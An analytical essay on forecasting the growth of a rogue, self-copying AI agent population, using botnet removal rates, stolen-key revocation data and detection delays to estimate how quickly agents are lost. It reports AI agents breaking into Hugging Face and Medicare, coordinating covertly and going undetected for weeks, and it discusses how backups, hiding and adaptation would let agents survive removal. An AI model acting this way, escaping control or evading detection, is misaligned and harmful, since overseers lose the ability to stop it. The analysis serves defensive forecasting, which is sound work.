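The public record in early October 2026 doesn't match the scenario. At the growth rate in the example above, about 25,000 rogue AIs would be running by 7 October. That month, Crawley and Tanaka presented their theory as a prediction made before anyone had observed a population takeoff.

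In the scenario, the rogue population's growth has caused a brief public panic by November, and governments have hastily assembled teams to fight it. The lack of a comparable reaction in the real world is fairly good evidence that nothing on that scale is happening. It can't rule out a few agents running unnoticed, since rogue agents would have good reasons to avoid detection.

The scenario's assumptions about what AI systems can do look more realistic than its population figures. Crawley and Tanaka say researchers have already observed three ingredients of a takeoff: strong hacking ability, groups that perform better as they grow, and groups that pursue goals nobody authorised. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, expects "the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially in the coming months", according to Vermes in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior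 as They Become More Advanced*. More robust deployments would presumably be harder to shut down, which would lower μ, but the statement includes no estimate of how much.

All three ingredients were present in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents shared what they had learned about security flaws on a message board they had set up inside OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR investigated that August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. That is more than the 463 in Crawley and Tanaka's example, but the comparison means little, because nobody has measured μ, κ or the collaboration gain for these agents. They were also running in an evaluation that OpenAI had set up, and the speed at which a company can stop agents on its own systems is a poor guide to how quickly anyone could find and remove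 them from other people's computers.

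## Can botnet removal rates supply those figures?

The model by Crawley and Tanaka needs μ, the fraction of agents that a population loses during one attempt to add more. Botnet records give losses per day or week, so we only need to assume how long an attempt lasts to convert them into μ. Choosing a record is harder, since the measured rates differ by a factor of more than 1,000, partly because the machines and defenders differed and partly because researchers measured different things.

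### The measured rates

If an attempt takes one day, as assumed in the table, μ is the fraction lost in a day. At a constant removal rate of h per day, this fraction is 1 − e^(−h). To keep the population constant, each unit has to add a successor every 1/h days on average, as shown in the last column.

| Record | What the rate measures | Rate per day | Lost in one day | One successor needed every |
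|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, median country | Net decay | 0.0013 | 0.13% | 778 days |
| Early Mirai, slow part | Net decay | 0.0046 | 0.5% | 216 days |
| Early Mirai, fast part | Net decay | 0.058 | 5.6% | 17 days |
| Mirai customers, no notice | Removal, from the median | 0.25 | 22% | 4 days |
| Mirai customers, quarantined | Removal, from the median | 0.64 | 47% | 38 hours |
| Mozi identifiers | Disappearance, from the median | 1.6 | 80% | 15 hours |

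The three net decay rates are lower limits on the removal rate, because new infections offset some of the losses. The times in the last column are therefore upper limits for those rows. For the Mirai customers, an infection was counted as over when the connection became clean and stayed clean. A Mozi identifier can disappear just because its device restarts, so the last row probably overstates removal.

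The last three rows are also based on median lifetimes and the assumption that infections ended at a constant rate, which the data contradict. Among the Mirai customers who received no notice, many infections ended within an hour, but about a quarter lasted more than 14 days.

A modeller could get almost any forecast by putting these values into Crawley and Tanaka's example. If each success adds one agent for every existing agent, even the tested group of 16 agents would grow with any of the three net decay rates. Under the same assumption, the critical population size is about 1,060 agents with the rate for customers who received no notice, and nearly 70 million with the rate for quarantined customers.

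### Which lifetime belongs in the model?

For a population to stay the same size, each unit must add one successor, on average, before it disappears. The average time it has to do this is the mean lifetime, which can be much longer than the median if a few units last very long. Mozi identifiers lasted 49 hours on average, so a bot had about two days to replace itself, rather than the median of 15 hours.

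The same correction applies to the Mirai customers who received no notice. Half were infected for at least 66 hours, 40% for at least five days and 26% for at least 14 days. The shortest infections consistent with these figures would average 4.6 days, compared with the four days in the table. The true mean was longer, but the experiment ended too early to measure it.

The result also depends on what researchers track. Mohammed and colleagues measured how long infected devices kept supplying copies of Mozi to new victims. For devices seen more than once, the mean was 8.68 days and the median was 11.

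| Mozi lifetime used | Length | Lost in one day at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Median lifetime of an identifier | 10.44 hours | 80% |
| Mean lifetime of an identifier | 48.82 hours | 39% |
| Mean time supplying the malware, single sightings left out | 8.68 days | 11% |

μ is the fraction of existing units that disappear, so even an accurate survival curve for new infections doesn't give it directly. Suppose again that the imaginary Magpie botnet stays at a steady size and gains 100 infections a day, of which 90 last six hours and ten last 20 days. 90% of new infections end within a day. But about 222 computers are infected at any moment, 200 of them with 20-day infections, and only about 15% of the 222 will be clean a day later. A model that used 90% for μ would greatly overstate the losses.

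Crawley and Tanaka also assume that the mix of different kinds of unit stays the same as the population grows or shrinks. Removal tends to change that mix. In Ullrich's two-part curve for early Mirai, the whole botnet shrinks at 0.040 a day at first and at less than 0.009 a day after 60 days. Each part's own rate stays constant, but by then most of the remaining devices belong to the slow part. A model could handle this by tracking fast and slow groups separately, each with its own μ.

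### Why use botnets at all?

Botnets provide some of the few long records of people trying to remove unwanted software from large numbers of computers they don't own. The rates at which botnets lose machines reflect inattentive owners, busy internet providers and old equipment, which would be hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Crawley and Tanaka based their definition of a unit partly on botnet models, which distinguish a machine that has been broken into from one that has joined the botnet.

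The records are most relevant to agents that run on hijacked computers. In laboratory demonstrations in 2026, language models broke into computers and copied themselves onto them. Crawley and Tanaka cite a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that a swarm of agents could take over internet infrastructure through persistent botnets. The owner of a hijacked computer might remove such an agent the same way as ordinary malware, by reinstalling the system, replacing the machine or disconnecting it.

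Some patterns also recur in very different botnets. Ullrich found a fast and a slow part in the decline of every outbreak he had examined since Code Red and Nimda in 2001. For SQL Slammer, a worm that attacked database servers, he put the fast part at a few hours and wrote that people "never" patched the remaining computers. Hijacked computers running AI agents are unlikely to all have equally attentive owners, so a model of these agents should probably include a slow part too.

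### A host is not an agent

A botnet record counts infected machines or their addresses, which may not match the number of agents, since one machine could run ten agents and one agent could use several machines. Most infected machines were also unlike those an agent would need, because a camera or home router can't run a large language model. In a worldwide telescope record of Mirai that Çetin and colleagues analysed, about 88% of the addresses belonged to consumer broadband providers and only 0.2% to hosting companies.

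An agent could still use a modest computer if it kept only its memory and control program there and sent its requests to a model hosted elsewhere. It would then stop working if it lost either the computer or its access to the model. If these losses happen independently, their rates add up:

h = h(computer) + h(access).

For example, if an agent loses its computer at the Conficker rate of 0.0013 a day and its access at 0.02 a day, the total loss rate is 0.0213 a day. Doubling the rate at which owners clean their computers would raise that total by only 6%, so even an accurate botnet rate may have almost no effect on the forecast.

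Backups work in the other direction. Suppose an agent keeps working as long as at least one of its two computers is available. Each computer has a removal rate h, and the agent finds replacements at a rate r. Starting with both computers, its mean lifetime is

(3h + r) / (2h²).

If each computer is lost at a rate h of 0.25 a day and replacements take a day on average, an agent running on two computers lasts an average of 14 days before it loses both. An agent on a single computer lasts four. Botnet removal rates can still be used for h, but μ has to be the rate at which agents are lost. Converting h into μ requires knowing how many computers an agent uses and how quickly it replaces them.

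### How long do stolen keys keep working?

Some of the closest available data on access come from API keys, which programs use as passwords for services such as cloud computing and hosted AI models. Developers sometimes publish them by mistake. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) examined about ten million websites and found 1,748 working keys for 14 services, including 283 for Amazon's cloud and 181 for OpenAI. They emailed the websites' owners, then checked the keys daily for two weeks and again after 172 days.

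GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) covers a longer period. The company, which sells tools for finding leaked keys and passwords, retested a group of these that had been valid in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and over 64% a year later.

| Keys and period | Still valid at start | Still valid at end | Rate per day | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website keys, first 14 days after notification | 1,175 | 865 | 0.022 | 32 days |
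| Website keys, next 158 days | 865 | 660 | 0.0017 | 13 months |
| Keys and passwords valid in 2022, January 2025 to January 2026 | nearly 70% | over 64% | about 0.0002 | nearly 8 years |

The number of valid website keys fell as the botnets did, quickly at first and then much more slowly. The notices probably caused some of the early losses, but Demir and colleagues had no randomly chosen control group. They report a drop of about 10% in the first month of exposure without notification. That figure is doubtful as a removal rate because they started with keys that were still valid in September 2025 and traced them back through older copies of the websites, so the sample excluded keys that owners had already revoked.

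The average exposure of 12 months has the same problem, because leaving out revoked keys makes it too high for keys in general. But the keys in the sample still worked when the researchers found them, so their full lifetimes would be longer than the measured exposure.

Deleting a key from a website doesn't disable it, so someone who copied it earlier can still use it. In the first 14 days after notification, the number of exposed keys fell by half, but the number of valid keys fell by only 26%. By day 172 the number of exposed keys had risen again, from 706 to 1,019, which Demir and colleagues attribute to developers accidentally republishing keys. A model should therefore use the rate at which owners revoke keys. GitGuardian blames slow revocation on companies' fear that replacing a key will interrupt their services.

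These rates mostly cover exposed keys, whether or not anyone was abusing them. An agent that used a stolen key could run up a bill or trigger an alarm, so the owner would probably revoke the key sooner. The measured rates are therefore better used as low estimates of how quickly an agent would lose access than as typical values.

Records of criminals who mine cryptocurrency on other people's cloud accounts would be closer still, since these criminals use computing power much as a rogue agent would. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) describes one case in which intruders took over a cloud server that also had access to hosted AI models. A single break-in can therefore provide both computing power and access to a model, but one case can't supply a removal rate. Published survival curves for hijacked cloud accounts or illicit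 miners would be more useful than any of the botnet records, but they are hard to find.

### Agents that disappear together

Many agents may depend on the same account, key or AI company. If the company closes the account, every agent that depends on it stops at once. The average loss can be the same as for independent agents, but the likely outcomes are very different.

Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 2% chance of disappearing on any day, and none adds a successor. If their losses are independent, about 133 will remain after 100 days. If all 1,000 depend on one account that has a 2% daily chance of closing, the expected number is also about 133, but there is an 87% chance that none will remain and a 13% chance that all 1,000 will. Crawley and Tanaka's equation calculates only the expected number, so it gives the same forecast in both cases.

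Botnets can depend on shared infrastructure too. Mohammed and colleagues compared Mozi with an active botnet that had attacked them from 2,866 addresses but supplied its malware from only seven servers, which lasted about 30 days on average. Mozi had no such weak point, because 165,989 of its own bots supplied copies of its malware.

However, existing bots may keep running after a botnet loses a download server, even though it can't infect new machines through that server. An agent can't continue without access to an AI model. Shared losses in botnets can therefore affect κ, the number of units added, while leaving μ almost unchanged, whereas an agent population could lose most of its members immediately.

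A model can include this by giving shared losses their own frequency and size, separate from the ordinary μ. Neither number can be calculated from a botnet's half-life. The website keys suggest that the sizes could be uneven, since some GitHub keys gave access to no code repositories and one gave access to 3,496. If agents depended on keys as unevenly, revoking a few keys could remove most of the population, while revoking many others would remove few agents.

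### How hard would defenders try?

Removal rates depend on how much someone wants the software gone. Asghari and colleagues suspected that some internet providers had ignored Conficker because its operators no longer controlled it. Providers might respond much faster to an AI agent that was attacking hospitals. They might also fail to notice an agent that used little computing power and caused the computer's owner no trouble.

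How quickly an infection is removed can depend on how much it inconveniences the owner. According to Ullrich, SQL Slammer disrupted its victims' own networks badly enough to force a fix, while Mirai usually didn't. A rogue agent that slowed down a company's servers would probably be removed sooner than one that used a spare computer at night, even if the same defenders were responsible for both.

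The Mirai experiment directly measured the effect of greater effort. Quarantine shortened the median infection from 66 to 26 hours, which raises the removal rate calculated from the median by a factor of about 2.5. This increase is large, but much smaller than the differences between botnets. Quarantine also took work that providers may not be able to expand quickly. When the quarantine was full, the provider sometimes sent customers only an email, which had no detectable effect in the experiment.

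Despite the difference in effort, a modeller can still use the removal rate from a neglected botnet as a low value of μ and the rate among the quarantined customers as a higher one, then test whether the forecast changes. But one measured rate can't show how μ would change as the population grew.

### Agents that respond to removal

Rogue agents could notice that others were disappearing and change their behavior. Human attackers already adapt to removal. The Hacker News (2025) describes an illicit mining campaign in which intruders turned on a setting that prevented victims from deleting the hijacked cloud servers until the victims turned it off. Amazon said this tactic could disrupt automated removal and that it showed an "intent to maximize the duration of mining operations."

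Some botnet records include similar responses. Torpig's operators moved their bots to new domains after ten days, and Mirai's operators changed their code. But the longest records in the table come from botnets that had largely stopped adapting. Conficker's operators had abandoned it, and Mozi received no updates during the measurements in 2025. If agents adapt faster than these two botnets did, a removal rate from either one could become too high even if it was right at first.

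An agent's attempts to avoid removal can also slow its growth. Suppose it halves its removal rate, h, by making fewer break-in attempts, but the time each attempt takes, τ, doubles. Over short intervals μ is roughly hτ, so μ stays the same. If the success rate and κ also stay the same, the threshold for growth doesn't change, but the population grows or shrinks half as fast. A model that represented hiding only by lowering μ would exaggerate how much hiding helps the agents.

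If the agents move to another computer before defenders act, the botnet removal rate may still be correct for computers, but fewer agents will be lost. If they learn to avoid detection altogether, the rate for computers also changes. Measuring their response would require following agents through repeated removal attempts, because a single takedown shows only how they behave before they have had time to learn.

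### Dying out by chance

A population of five agents might die out because of a few unlucky days, which will rarely happen to a botnet with 10,000 bots. The agents can die out even if, on average, they add successors faster than they disappear, so the average growth rate does not show whether a small population will survive.

Suppose each agent independently adds another at a rate b and disappears at a rate h. The next event for a single agent is a loss with probability h/(b + h), and otherwise an addition, which leaves two agents. Let x be the chance that one agent and all its successors eventually die out. If there are two, both groups have to die out, which happens with probability x². Therefore

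x = h/(b + h) + [b/(b + h)]x².

The solutions are 1 and h/b. When b is larger than h, the chance of dying out is h/b starting with one agent and (h/b)^n starting with n agents. With b at 0.12 a day and h at 0.10, a population that starts with one agent dies out 83% of the time. One that starts with ten dies out 16% of the time, and one that starts with 50 dies out about once in 9,000 runs.

The formula assumes that agents are lost independently. If all ten use the same stolen key, revoking it can remove them all at once, so 16% would be much too low. The formula also assumes that the agents work independently. If they collaborate, chance losses can push a group below its critical size, after which further losses become more likely.

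A botnet removal rate could supply h in this calculation, but the calculation also needs the starting number of agents, how often agents disappear together, and b. Accounting for chance requires a model that gives the probability of each outcome, especially when someone has released only a few agents, though the average μ can stay the same.

### How long did detection take in 2026?

Two incidents at OpenAI give some evidence about the delay before anyone tries to remove an agent. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. The company traced the attack to them about a week later, on 20 July. In June, OpenAI agents gained access to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, and nobody noticed until August, one to three months later depending on the exact dates.

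These are only detection delays, because OpenAI could switch the agents off once it knew what they were doing. For agents on hijacked computers, removal time would also include the time needed to get owners or providers to act.

About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but they provide only one observation of a detection delay because OpenAI traced them in one investigation. The two known incidents may also have been easier to discover than others, which would make their delays shorter than typical.

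A constant removal rate describes a delay like this poorly. Many Mirai infections ended in the first hour, but an agent that nobody has detected may face almost no risk of removal at first. The risk could then rise sharply for every agent involved in the same incident. The survival curve would start flat and then drop, instead of declining steeply at first and then having a long tail.

Delay matters most when the population grows quickly, because most of its members are then new. Suppose a population doubles every 12 days and no agents disappear in their first 60 days. At any moment, about two-thirds of its agents are more than a week old, but only 3% are more than 60 days old. If defenders find agents only after 60 days, they can remove at most that 3%, however well their shutdown procedure works. A model would need this delay as a separate parameter, because the usual removal rate μ is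 the same for agents of every age.

### What can a modeller borrow?

The most transferable finding is that some lifetimes are short and others are long. A modeller can start with at least two groups of computers with different lifetimes, instead of one average lifetime, and allow replaced or cleaned computers to become available again. The methods for interpreting counts also transfer.

For agents on hijacked computers, the measured host losses give a rough range for testing a model. If each computer supports one agent and there are no shared losses, agents that each add a successor every day would outgrow the losses in all six records, because the mean lifetimes were longer than a day. Agents that each need three years to add one would decline in number even at Conficker's slow loss rate. Between these growth rates, the forecast depends on the computer and the defenders. The key data give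 low estimates of how quickly agents would lose access to an AI model, but no firm upper limit on how quickly an owner or provider would respond to actual abuse.

Botnet data do not show how long an agent's attempt lasts, how many agents each success adds, or how well agents can replace lost computers and keys. Shared dependence, adaptation and detection delay also need new measurements. Cloud companies are well placed to provide some of these measurements, because their logs can show when someone first misused an account and when the misuse stopped. To calculate μ from those dates, they would also need to report how many agents used each account, whether any moved elsewhere, and which accounts were still active when the measurements ended.
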